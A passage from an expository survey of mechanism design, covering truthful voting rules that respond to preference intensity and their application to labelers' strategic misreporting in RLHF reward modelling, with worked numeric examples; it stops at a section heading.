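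These mechanisms also assume that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, which is not true for somebody who wants one new park but not two. Hylland's theorem allows people to have any utilities for the bundles, so its conclusion need not hold when values must add up. For example, if three people with such values take a separate majority vote on each question, nobody can gain by lying and unanimity holds, but the result is not a random dictatorship.

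Under the narrower assumption, a strategy-proof rule can use majority votes but apparently cannot respond to intensity. Hortala-Vallve (2009), in *Inefficiencies on linking decisions*, studies strategy-proof rules for a finite number of decisions when preferences are separable across them. He finds that no such rule is ex ante efficient. Even a rule that only has to satisfy unanimity cannot respond to intensity when the range of possible preferences is unrestricted. A mechanism that does respond to intensity can therefore make honesty the best choice only on average.

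### Where a cap on strong claims fails

If a town chooses the site of its only hospital once, residents have no other decision to save their votes for. Relaxing strategy-proofness does not solve this problem by itself. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) report in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* that, for a single decision, only a dictatorship can be ex ante efficient and also make honesty each voter's best strategy on average.

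Whoever sets the agenda can also affect how much people's votes achieve. A chair might schedule an alarming proposal first, so that opponents spend their votes defeating it before the chair brings up the proposal they really want. In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011), each committee member has one bonus vote for a known series of proposals. A condition that guarantees an improvement over majority voting applies when the order of the proposals is fixed from outside, so it does not cover a chair who chooses the order. The linked rule has a similar weakness, because a chair could add questions that matter only to the other side, whose members would then have to protect more with the same number of marks.

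People whose stakes are always high gain least from a cap. Suppose access to a building matters greatly to a disabled resident, who values every question about it at 2, while a neighbour values each one at 1. Ideally, the resident would win every disagreement. If each must mark half the questions, both mark at random and each wins half the time, as they would with a coin toss. Ranking the questions does not help either, because a ranking shows which ones matter more to the resident but not how much they matter compared with the neighbour's concerns. Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem allows a larger quota for someone who feels strongly more often. But the group would need to learn who does from some other source, since anybody could claim to feel strongly more often to get more marks.

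## When people expect others to report honestly, 2009 to 2025

Limits on strong claims require a series of decisions, and even then honesty is the best strategy only on average. A town choosing the site of its only hospital makes a single decision, but it could still accept a rule under which honesty is best on average. Economists who studied single decisions under this standard found truthful rules that use strength of preference almost perfectly. They also found that no rule does so perfectly unless one person decides, and that the best rules depend on knowing how common each kind of preference is.

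### Honesty on average

A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is the best choice on average for anyone who expects the others to be honest. The average is over the others' preferences, which the person does not know but can assign probabilities to. Strategy-proofness requires honesty to be best whatever the others report, so every strategy-proof rule also meets this weaker standard.

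*Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) shows by example that the Borda count meets only the weaker requirement. Two people each give 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second and 0 to their last, and a random draw breaks ties. Suppose person 1 values the options *a*, *b* and *c* at 1, 0.9 and 0, and person 2 ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. If both report honestly, every option gets one point, and the three-way tie is worth about 0.63 to person 1. If person 1 instead reports the ranking *b*, *a*, *c*, then *b* wins and person 1 gets 0.9.

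If person 1 knows only that person 2 is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, an honest ballot gives a 23/36 chance to *a*, 11/36 to *b* and 2/36 to *c*. Every other ballot gives the options the same three chances in a different order, so the honest ballot is best however much person 1 likes *b*.

Whether an honest ballot is best for person 1 depends on what person 1 believes about person 2. If person 1 believes that person 2 almost certainly ranks *a* last and is equally likely to prefer *b* or *c*, an honest ballot is worth about 0.77 to person 1 and the false one about 0.9. A designer who relies on Bayesian incentive compatibility therefore has to know these probabilities, and the participants have to believe them too.

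### Paying with a smaller chance of the favourite

Börgers and Postl applied the weaker standard to the couple choosing a restaurant. Person 1 likes *a* best and person 2 likes *c* best. They value the compromise *b* at *x* and *y* respectively. Each knows their own value but knows only that the other's is drawn independently from a distribution that can produce any number between 0 and 1. The efficient rule chooses *b* whenever *x* + *y* exceeds 1. Börgers and Postl proved that no rule can do this and also make honest reporting each person's best choice on average.

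The argument uses probability in place of money. Under a truthful rule, someone who reports a higher value for the compromise, *b*, gets a higher chance of *b*. If that extra chance came entirely from the person's worst option, everybody would report the highest value. Some of it must therefore come from the person's favourite, and the amount must be worth giving up for people who value *b* highly but not for those who don't.

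The impossibility follows directly when the rule gives one person's utility more weight. If person 1 counts slightly more, the efficient rule chooses *a* whenever *b* loses, so *c* never wins. Person 2, whose favourite is *c*, then can't give up any chance of *c* for a better chance of *b*, and always does best to claim that *b* is as good as *c*.

With equal weights, *a* and *c* are equally good for the couple, so the rule can divide the remaining probability between them in whatever way rewards honesty. One way to try this is to copy the charges that Vickrey, Clarke and Groves devised. When *b* loses, person 1 gets *a* with probability 1 − *y*, and person 2 gets *c* with probability 1 − *x*. Person 1 then prefers *b* exactly when *x* exceeds 1 − *y*, which is when the efficient rule chooses *b*. The same is true of person 2, so both would be honest. But the two probabilities add up to more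 than 1 whenever *x* + *y* is less than 1. If *x* is 0.4 and *y* is 0.3, for example, *a* would need a probability of 0.7 and *c* a probability of 0.6, for a total of 1.3.

No other division avoids the problem, because every efficient and truthful rule must give the same probabilities on average. Someone who values *b* at 1 must get it for certain, and truthfulness then determines how likely people with lower values must be to get their favourite. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a person who values *b* at *t* would need an expected utility of (1 + *t*²)/2. This averages 2/3 per person, or about 1.333 for the couple, but an efficient rule produces an average total of only 1.167.

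A small change to the rule makes up the difference. The main obstacle to honesty is that the rule guarantees *b* to people who value it at 1, and everybody else could imitate them. Börgers and Postl looked at rules that also refuse the compromise when either person values it below some minimum, and found that the best minimum is about 0.087. Someone who values *b* at 1 then gets it with probability 0.913, and the amounts that honesty requires for everybody else fall too. The couple lose very little, because the total for *b* in the cases they give up is at most 1.087, compared with 1 for a coin flip between the favourites.

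The loss is about 0.019% of the couple's combined utility. Börgers and Postl then used a computer to search all possible rules for people with 80 possible values each, and found one that loses only about 0.015%. Even if we count only the gain over a coin flip, this rule achieves about 99.9% of it, compared with three quarters for the rounding rule and one sixth for the quadratic lottery.

The loss stayed below 0.025% for each of the 100 distributions of values tested. It was larger when one person's utility counted for more, rising to about 5% and then falling as the weight grew. A truthful rule must then sometimes choose the favourite of the person with less weight, which the efficient rule never does. The loss is also larger if each person can insist on a coin flip instead. With all values equally likely, the best rule then chooses *b* only when the scores total more than 1.25, and loses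 about 2.23%.

Börgers and Postl also tried giving people more weight the more they say they like the compromise. Under the efficient rule for those weights, raising a report from 0 to 0.5 increases both the chance of *b* and the chance of the person's own favourite, so nobody would report less than 0.5. If the weight instead falls as the report rises, raising it from 0 to 0.5 only lowers the chance of the favourite, so anyone whose true value is in that range would report 0.

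These results are encouraging for two people whose rankings are known to be opposite and whose values come from a known distribution. Börgers and Postl planned to study pairs whose rankings are also private, and suspected that only numerical methods would find the best rules.

### Why full efficiency needs a dictator

Kikuchi and Koriyama proved the impossibility for any number of people and options, showing that a rule is ex ante efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if it is dictatorial. They assume that each person's utility for each option can be any number between 0 and 1, that every combination of utilities is possible, and that no single combination has positive probability. The theorem allows people's preferences to be correlated, as when neighbours tend to agree, and also covers rules that use lotteries.

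The first step of the proof shows that an ex ante efficient rule must maximize a weighted sum of utilities. With two people, we can draw each rule as a point on a graph of their expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two rules gives a point on the line between theirs, so the points for all rules fill a shape without dents. An efficient rule lies on the upper edge of this shape, and a straight line touches the edge there without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives the two people's weights. The rule must therefore choose the option with the highest weighted total for almost every combination of utilities. With more people, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions.

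The second step shows that someone will exaggerate. If the rule is not dictatorial, at least two people have positive weight, so at least one of them has no more than half of the total. Whatever the others report, that person is never hurt by raising the score of their best option or lowering the score of their worst. Raising the best option's score can change the result only by making that option win, and lowering the worst option's score can change it only by making that option lose.

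For example, suppose person 1 has a weight of 0.4 and person 2 has 0.6, and they must choose between two options. Person 1 values *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.4, and person 2 values them at 0.5 and 0.8. With honest reports, the weighted totals are 0.58 for *a* and 0.64 for *b*, so *b* wins. If person 1 reports 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, the totals become 0.70 and 0.48, and *a* wins.

Under the limit of one half, the others together have at least as much weight as this person, so their reports can bring any two options close enough for a small change in one score to matter. Every combination of reports is possible, so such close cases have positive probability and exaggeration helps on average. Reporting 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst is therefore better than honesty for almost everyone in this position. Only a dictatorship avoids the problem, because a dictator gets their favourite without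 exaggerating and nobody else's report counts.

The proof relies on people whose best option is worth less than 1 or whose worst is worth more than 0, so it does not apply when everyone's scores run from 0 to 1. With two options, rescaling turns the sum of utilities into a majority vote, which is strategy-proof and not dictatorial. Under the theorem's definition, that vote is inefficient because it ignores how strongly people feel. With three or more options, people can still misstate their score for a middle option, as in the restaurant example.

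In a 2022 article, Kikuchi and Koriyama found the same incentive among groups, such as states or parties, that vote as blocs. Each group decides how to divide its voting weight between two options. If no group has more than half of the total weight, each does best by putting all its weight behind the option most of its members prefer, whatever the other groups do. All the groups would be better off under some other arrangement, but none gains by abandoning this winner-take-all rule on its own.

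### When small changes must have small effects

The failure of an efficient rule does not show how far a truthful rule can respond to intensity, because efficiency is the most that a designer could ask for. In *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (working paper 2016, journal article 2020), Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues make the much more pessimistic claim that every truthful rule satisfying a continuity condition responds only to rankings. How much this excludes depends on which of two continuity conditions the rule must satisfy.

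The argument starts with all truthful rules, without assuming continuity. Such a rule must give a person the same lottery if they double all their figures or add the same amount to each, because these changes leave their preferences between lotteries unchanged. The only exceptions are rare cases in which the person is exactly indifferent between two lotteries, and the rule could use the size of the figures to choose between them.

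The weaker continuity condition requires that the lottery not jump when someone's utilities change slightly and their ranking stays the same. It rules out those rare exceptions and little else. A truthful rule can satisfy it and still respond to intensity. In one example from Ehlers and colleagues, a single person with utilities of 1, θ and 0 gets their first choice with probability 1/2 − θ²/4, their second with probability θ/2 and their last with the remaining probability. This rule is closely related to the quadratic lottery.

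The stronger condition, uniform continuity, requires a small change in the figures to have a small effect, however large or small the figures are. Suppose one person's utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0, and another's are 1, 0.1 and 0. Since a truthful rule ignores units, we can divide everything by 1,000 without changing either lottery. The figures are now 0.001, 0.0009 and 0 for one person, and 0.001, 0.0001 and 0 for the other. They differ by less than 0.001, so the two lotteries must be nearly the same. Dividing by ever larger numbers brings the figures as close together as we like, so the lotteries must be identical. The same argument applies to any two people with the same ranking, so the rule can use only rankings.

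Ehlers and colleagues defend continuity by arguing that small changes in people's reports should not change the outcome dramatically. This is persuasive when the figures have natural units, such as the minutes each resident would spend travelling to a new clinic. If all of somebody's travel times are close to zero, an error of a few seconds should hardly matter. But a truthful rule cannot use those units, so the group loses nothing by first rescaling each person's figures to run from 0 to 1. Nobody's figures are then all close to zero, and a rule can satisfy the stronger condition while still responding to intensity. Under the quadratic lottery, for example, changing the middle score by 0.01 changes each probability by at most about 0.003.

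*Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft, called the continuity condition "mild" in its abstract, but the 2016 abstract drops the word. The draft also shows that a rule that lets one person choose the best lottery from a suitable fixed set, like the round menu, satisfies the weaker version of the condition but not the stronger one.

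Even modest-looking rules can fail the basic requirement that the outcome not depend on the units people use to report utility. For example, a group could give each option a probability proportional to its total reported utility, so that an option with 40% of the total wins 40% of the time. The outcome changes smoothly with the reports, but anyone who doubles all their figures gains influence. Ehlers and colleagues use their theorem to show that this rule is not strategy-proof.

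The conclusions for Bayesian incentive compatibility are the same but apply only to averages. Under the stronger condition, the average chance that a person's report gives each option depends only on how they rank the options, whatever they believe about other people. The outcome for a particular combination of reports may still depend on strength of preference, as long as the effects cancel out on average.

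### Votes between two options

With only two options, the same conclusion holds without any continuity condition. Suppose a group is deciding whether to approve a reform. Everyone who favours it wants the highest chance of approval, whether they would gain 1 or 100. If one favourable report gave a better average chance than another, every supporter would send the better one. A truthful rule must therefore give all favourable reports the same average chance of approval, and the same holds among unfavourable reports.

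The designer can still use prior knowledge of how strongly people tend to feel. If people's values are independent and come from the same distribution, the best truthful rule is a majority vote with a suitable threshold. Suppose nine people vote on a reform that gives supporters an average gain of 10 and opponents an average loss of 30. The group should approve the reform if at least seven people favour it, because the expected total gain is then at least 70 and the expected total loss at most 60. With only six supporters, the expected gain would be 60 and the expected loss 90.

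In a 2012 article, Patrick Schmitz and Thomas Tröger studied the case in which both the people and the two options are alike in advance. According to Kikuchi and Koriyama, the article shows that ordinary majority rule is then the best Bayesian incentive compatible rule if values are independent, though another rule may be better if they are correlated. Among strategy-proof rules, the best is a weak majority rule, under which a coin toss decides unless one side has enough support.

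In 2014, Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim allowed people to differ in how much they have at stake on average, and found that the efficient truthful rules are weighted majority rules. People with higher average stakes get votes with more weight, however strongly they feel about the particular decision. The weights come from the designer's knowledge of each person, so nobody can increase their weight by claiming to care more. This somewhat helps the disabled resident who always has more at stake than a neighbour, if the group can establish that difference without relying on the resident's own reports.

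The designer can also use average intensities in this way when there are more than two options along a line, such as small, medium and large budgets. *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) studies strategy-proof rules that use no chance, treat people alike and never choose an option when everyone would prefer another. In its model, such a rule must add a fixed number of imaginary votes to the real ones and choose the median. With two voters, there is one imaginary vote. If the designer places it on the medium budget and the voters choose small and large, the rule chooses medium. The designer can place the imaginary votes according to how strongly people tend to feel, but the rule uses only each voter's favourite option.

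Many groups cannot give particular members extra votes. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, consider a homeowners' association that must treat all its members alike, although some have far more at stake in projects such as renovating the pool. They prove that with two members, one of two simple voting rules is always best: approve a project if at least one member votes for it, or only if both do. With three or more members, a truthful rule that takes strength of preference into account can sometimes do better than any rule that only counts votes.

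The example has three members. The first two almost always either gain 10 from the reform or lose 100, with equal probability. The third almost always gains 1 or loses 1. Other values are possible but very rare. If exactly two members favour the reform, there is nearly a two-thirds chance that the member who opposes it would lose 100, so the best rule that only counts votes requires unanimity. The table compares this rule with one that uses the reported values.

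| Reported values, in any order | Total | Rule that reads intensity | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all positive | above 0 | approve | approve |
| 10, 10, −1 | 19 | approve | reject |
| 1, 1, −100 | −98 | approve | reject |
| −100, −100, −100 | −300 | approve | reject |
| anything else | varies | reject | reject |

On average, the three members get a combined value of about 2.6 under unanimity and about 5 under the rule that uses intensity. The gain comes from approving the reform when two members gain 10 and the third loses 1. The rule also approves the reform after reports of 1, 1 and −100, and even when all three members report a loss of 100. These combinations almost never occur, and although approving the reform in these cases looks absurd, the rule must do so to keep people honest. If it rejected the reform after three reports of −100, the third member could lower the chance of approval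 from 1/4 to 0 by claiming a loss of 100. Approving it keeps the chance at 1/4 whatever that member reports. Similarly, approving the reform after reports of 1, 1 and −100 gives the first two members the same chance of approval whether they report 1 or 10.

The reports in this rule mainly identify the members who have a lot at stake. A rule that could use names would achieve almost the same result by approving the reform whenever the first two members favoured it. Azrieli and colleagues found examples with three members in which using reported intensity nearly doubles the group's expected welfare, and say that the ratio can be higher with more members. They also note that these rules are sensitive to the distribution of values, which everyone must know, and that requiring strategy-proofness would rule them out. A real association would have trouble defending a rule that approves a project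 when every member reports a heavy loss.

### Two ballots for each ranking

With three or more options, a truthful rule can respond to intensity without such odd outcomes, even when the people and the options are alike in advance. Kim assumes that each person's values are independent of the others' and all rankings are equally likely. The best rule that uses only rankings then scores each position on the ballot by the average utility people have for the option they rank there. With three options, if the value of a second choice is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its average is 1/2, so the best such rule is the Borda count.

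Kim improves on it by letting people choose between two ballots for each ranking. In the example with two voters and three options, both ballots give 1 point to the first choice and 0 to the last, but one gives about 0.85 to the second choice and the other about 0.35. Voters do best to use the first ballot if they value their second choice above about 0.71, and the second ballot otherwise. The scores 0.85 and 0.35 are the average values that these two groups place on their second choice.

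Two situations determine which ballot is better for someone who ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*. If the other voter ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, a higher score for *b* makes *b* more likely to beat *a*, which hurts this voter. If the other voter ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, a higher score for *b* can make *b* win where a coin flip would otherwise decide between *a* and *c*, which helps anyone who values *b* above 1/2. The two effects balance when the voter values *b* at 1/√2, or about 0.71.

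The table compares the two voters' combined expected utility under four rules. With only two voters, choosing the option with the most first places is the same as drawing one voter at random and choosing that voter's favorite.

| Rule | Combined utility | Honest on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places, ties at random | 1.500 | yes |
| Borda count | 1.583 | yes |
| Two ballots for each ranking | 1.625 | yes |
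| Adding up exact scores, if everyone were honest | 1.639 | no |

Adding up exact scores fails because voters would report extreme scores. If the other person were honest, a voter would do best to score their second choice 1 if they valued it above 0.75, and 0 otherwise. The two-ballot rule includes a milder version of this response, and recovers three quarters of what the Borda count loses compared with honest exact scores. The rule jumps when a voter's value for their second choice crosses 0.71, so it fails even the weaker condition of Ehlers and colleagues.

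Kim's 2017 article states the general result that some truthful cardinal rule achieves higher total utility than any rule based on rankings. The general proof in the 2013 draft requires at least five voters with the same distribution of values. For three options, the rule belongs to a family Roger Myerson described in 2002, in which every voter chooses between two fixed scores for their second choice. The family also includes plurality voting, the Borda count and approval voting.

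Kim's results assume that all rankings are equally likely, which is rarely true in an election with well-known candidates. Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen showed in 2004 that this kind of assumption matters a great deal. As Kikuchi and Koriyama describe the 2004 theorem, for almost any independent beliefs voters might have, only a dictatorial rule based on rankings makes honesty best on average for every voter. A rule fails under this theorem even if the only voters who would lie are nearly indifferent between two options.

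The harm may be small when beliefs are only slightly uneven. In the Borda example with two voters, swapping *a* and *b* on the ballot moves a probability of one third from the favourite to the second choice. If uneven beliefs meant that the swap also reduced the chance of the worst option by one percentage point, only voters who value their second choice above about 0.97 would gain from it, and they would gain at most about 0.01.

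## Misreported feedback in AI training, 2023 to 2026

The Borda count also appears, unintentionally, in the training of AI systems. Developers usually shape a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People known as labelers see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers usually pool these choices without tracking who made them, and use them to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

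The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which a response with score *r* beats one with score *s* with probability e^*r*/(e^*r* + e^*s*). A response that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points wins about 95%. Each choice is an ordinal report, because the labeler says only which response is better. Over many comparisons, however, a labeler who nearly always picks the same kind of response counts as caring more than one who wavers.

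In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that standard RLHF implicitly combines people's preferences by the Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding as a reason for labelers to misreport. When labelers compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score. With three options, the Borda count also ranks them by the number of comparisons they win.

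Suppose five labelers compare the responses *a*, *b* and *c*. From best to worst, three rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Response *b* wins 7 of the 15 comparisons, *a* wins 6 and *c* wins 2, so *b* gets the highest score, although most labelers like *a* best. If two of the three who like *a* best claim that *c* is better than *b*, then *b* drops to 5 wins and *a* gets the highest score. The lie does not hurt them as long as *c* stays behind *a*.

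### One labeler against ten

Other researchers had already adapted the charges of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications and look for a way to prevent lying in feedback without them. Their paper first circulated in March 2025 and later appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

The model describes each response by a list of features, such as accuracy or length. A labeler's reward from a response is a weighted sum of its features, and only the labeler knows the weights. Each labeler compares a fixed list of pairs of responses. A labeler who misreports gives the answers that someone with different weights would give. The developer wants the chatbot to give labelers the highest average reward. Nobody rescales the rewards, so a labeler with larger weights has more influence on the average.

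A labeler can gain by misreporting preferences. In a small example, response *a* has half a unit of each of two features, and response *b* has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. The total value is 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so a developer who maximizes the total chooses *a*, which is worth 0.5 to labeler 1. If labeler 1 falsely reports a weight of −1 on the second feature, the reported total for *a* falls to 0.5. The developer then chooses *b*, which is worth 0.75 to labeler 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie also works when the developer maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler instead of the total.

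The damage can be much larger than the liar's gain. The table fills in the general example with numbers. Ten labelers care about accuracy, an eleventh wants responses to mention a product, and nobody cares about formality. The weights in each report may have an overall size of at most 10.

| | Accuracy | Product mentions | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response *a* | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Response *b* | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |
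| True weights of labelers 1 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights of labeler 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights labeler 11 reports | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With honest reports, *a* has a total value of 9.9 and *b* has 0.1. Labeler 11 can make *b* win by claiming a weight of 10 on formality, because *b* is very formal. This raises the reported total for *b* to 9.95, just above the 9.9 for *a*. Overstating the wish for product mentions would not be enough, because *b* has so few of them. When *b* wins, labeler 11 gains 0.1, and the group's true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

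The example works only because the other labelers care much less than the rules allow them to claim. If their weights on accuracy were 2 instead of 1, *a* would lead by about 19.7, and no single permitted report could reverse that. One liar can therefore do this much harm only when the rules allow reports far stronger than people's typical preferences. A developer could narrow the permitted range, but then anyone who really does care ten times as much couldn't report it.

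### At most one share in *k*

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with *k* labelers, no truthful (strategy-proof) method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible welfare. For ten labelers that is 10%, however many comparisons they make.

The proof turns a vote into a training problem. Each option becomes a response with its own feature, and each labeler's ranking sets their weights so that their first choice is worth 1, their second just under 1, and the others almost nothing. If the method never uses chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities. The method may always follow one labeler. Everyone else might then rank that labeler's favourite last and that labeler's second choice first, so the chosen response is worth about 1 in total and the other nearly *k*, the number of labelers. Or the method may only ever choose between two fixed responses,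 and everyone might value both at almost nothing.

Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so the limit also has to cover lotteries, and the proof has a gap there. Kleine Buening and colleagues take Gibbard's theorem to mean that a truthful rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and duple rules, but the theorem allows any unilateral rules in place of the dictatorships. One such rule draws a labeler at random and tosses a coin between that labeler's two best responses. The proof uses a case in which all labelers have different favourites but share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. In that case, the coin-toss rule picks the shared response half the time, so it gets more than half of the best welfare, whatever *k* is.

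That rule fails if the shared response is everyone's third choice and still worth nearly 1, because the rule then never picks that response. If the shared response is everyone's twentieth choice, a truthful rule that draws one labeler and treats the responses alike can pick it at most one time in twenty. But this repair covers only some rules. Gibbard's theorem applies to voters who might have any utilities that fit their rankings, while the proof assigns each ranking a single set of utilities. With utilities fixed in this way, a rule can be truthful without being a mixture of Gibbard's kind. Lederer's rule, for example, is not such a mixture, but it is truthful for voters who value their second choice at exactly 0.5.

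The limit still holds, and we can prove it from the fact that nobody rescales the rewards. Suppose each of ten labelers has a response that only they value, and that its reward to them is either 1 or 0.001. Under a truthful method, the chance that a labeler's response is chosen cannot depend on which reward they report, because they would always report the one that gave the higher chance. If all ten report 0.001, their chances add up to at most 1, so at least one labeler's response has a chance of 0.1 or less. If that labeler's reward is 1 instead, the chance stays the same, so the expected total is at most about 0.101, while choosing that response for certain would give 1. The argument applies to any number of labelers and any way of randomizing the choice.

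If no reward is negative, a random dictatorship reaches the limit by choosing the favourite response of one labeler, each of whom has a 1/*k* chance of being picked. The limit is much less severe if the developer rescales everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1, as in score voting. For three possible responses, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen combined two truthful rules into a lottery that guarantees about 66% of the best rescaled total, even for a large group. Much of the loss therefore comes from trying to maximize a sum in units that a truthful method cannot use.

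### A median for each feature

To get past the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the chatbot can adjust each feature separately. Whatever amounts of accuracy, length and formality someone asks for, within fixed ranges, there is some way of responding that has those amounts on average. They then propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable. It has three steps:

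1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, find the median weight across labelers, for every combination of weights inside the margins.
3. Judge each possible way of responding by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the one that does best.

If the estimates are exact, the chatbot should have as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, because the features can be adjusted separately. With an odd number of labelers, the median is positive exactly when most labelers have a positive weight, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A labeler who wants more formality gains nothing by claiming a weight of 10 instead of 1, and claiming a negative weight can only help those who want less.

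Labelers can again gain by exaggerating if the features are tied together. Suppose the only possible responses are *a* and *b* from the example with two labelers, so getting more of the first feature means giving up the second. Three labelers have weights of (1, 0.45), (3, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.6) on the two features. The medians are 1 and 0.6, which make *a* worth 0.8 and *b* worth 0.75, so the method chooses *a*. The labeler with weights of (1, 0.45) likes *b* slightly better. By claiming a weight of 2 on the first feature, this labeler raises the median for that feature to 2, which makes *b* worth 1.5 and *a* only 1.3. In real chatbots, features such as caution and helpfulness are often hard to change separately, so it is a strong assumption that features can vary independently.

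Even with separate features, the method is only approximately truthful, because developers have to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. Someone who slightly prefers formal responses may make a few choices that suggest the opposite, which may give the estimated weight the wrong sign. Exaggerating the preference makes that error less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from misreporting is at most proportional to √(*d*/*n*), ignoring a small logarithmic term, where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore roughly halves the bound.

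The bound also depends on how well a labeler's comparisons cover every way of responding that training could produce. Results on RLHF with honest labelers usually need good coverage only of the best way of responding, but a lie could lead training to any of them. Another factor in the bound grows almost exponentially with the largest possible reward, and is about 150 if rewards can reach 5. A labeler with very strong preferences picks the same side almost every time, so their choices reveal little about exactly how strong those preferences are.

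Kleine Buening and colleagues state that the method approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound on the loss from estimation errors. The rest of the loss comes from using medians in place of averages. They state in a lemma that the two converge as the group grows, for any distribution of weights without heavy tails.

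The lemma holds for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. Suppose one labeler in five puts a weight of 5 on some feature and the other four put a weight of −1. The average weight is 0.2 and the median is −1, however many labelers there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the best choice is 1, which gives an average reward of 0.2. The median method chooses −1, which gives −0.2. So the method can come close to the best result when the two sides care about equally, but not when a minority cares much more than the majority, which is the case cardinal reports are meant to handle.

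### Summing up a model by its effects

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also describe preferences by weights on features, but do not need the features to be separately adjustable. They set aside how to estimate people's weights and ask how a developer should combine those weights. Their main tool is a short summary of a model's effects on people, which they call its impact.

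Suppose an AI system decides which of two food banks gets a delivery, and people care about need and nearness. In half the cases, the first food bank scores 2 points higher on need and 1 point lower on nearness. In the other half, the two are equal on need and the first scores 2 points higher on nearness. The system picks the first food bank 90% of the time in the first half and 30% of the time in the second. Compared with a coin toss, its choices score on average 0.4 points higher on need and 0.4 points lower on nearness, so its impact is (0.4, −0.4). Somebody with weights of 3 on need and 1 on nearness is therefore better off by 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, while somebody with weights of 1 and 3 is worse off by 0.8.

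The impact therefore contains everything needed to work out each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set, and that every impact strictly inside it belongs to exactly one model, ignoring differences that don't affect the models' decisions. Finding the model with the highest total welfare then means finding the point in this set farthest in the direction of people's average weights.

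The shape also helps describe truthful rules. By the menu principle, a truthful rule offers each person a menu of impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues focus on a family of truthful rules that they can describe exactly.

In this family of rules, everyone in effect votes on each decision the system will face. The developer uses a person's reported weights only to work out which option that person prefers, and ignores how strongly they prefer it. The chance of choosing an option may depend on the votes in any way, as long as an extra vote for the option never lowers it and a unanimous vote makes it certain. All such rules are strategy-proof and satisfy unanimity. A person's welfare is a sum over decisions, and each vote affects only its own decision, so an honest vote is best on every decision. Overstating a weight either leaves the person's votes unchanged or turns some of them against the person's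 own preferences.

Random dictatorship belongs to the family because it draws one person at random for each decision, so an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. Hylland's theorem does not rule out other mechanisms here, because it assumes a much wider range of utilities than weights on features allow.

### One model in place of a lottery

Training a separate model for every person and drawing one of them each time would be cumbersome, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can usually do the same job. Suppose the people with weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3) in the food example have equal chances of being drawn. The single model should choose the first food bank half the time in the first kind of case, where they disagree, and every time in the second kind, where they agree.

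A single system can come very close to this by choosing according to the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula with weights of 2 on need and 4 on nearness. In the first kind of case, the two food banks score equally, so the system picks each half the time. In the second kind, the first food bank scores 8 points higher, and the system picks it about 99.97% of the time. Larger weights can bring that probability as close to 100% as the developer likes, though never all the way.

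When there are many more kinds of decisions than features, a single model cannot match the vote shares on every decision. It can still match the impact, so everyone's expected welfare is the same as under the lottery.

Random dictatorship again counts strong preferences no more than weak ones. Suppose one person among 100 would gain 1,000 from the first of two options, and the other 99 would each gain 1 from the second. Choosing the first option gives a total of 1,000, but a random dictatorship chooses it only 1% of the time, so its expected total is about 108. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure the share of the best welfare achieved, which is 11% here, well above their limit of 1% for 100 people. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure gains over a coin toss, which would give about 550. The best choice gains about 450 on that measure, while random dictatorship loses about 440. Wojtowicz and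 colleagues accordingly find that random dictatorship guarantees no share of the best gain, however the chances are divided. The loss is small when people's preferences are similarly strong.

### Is ordinary RLHF truthful?

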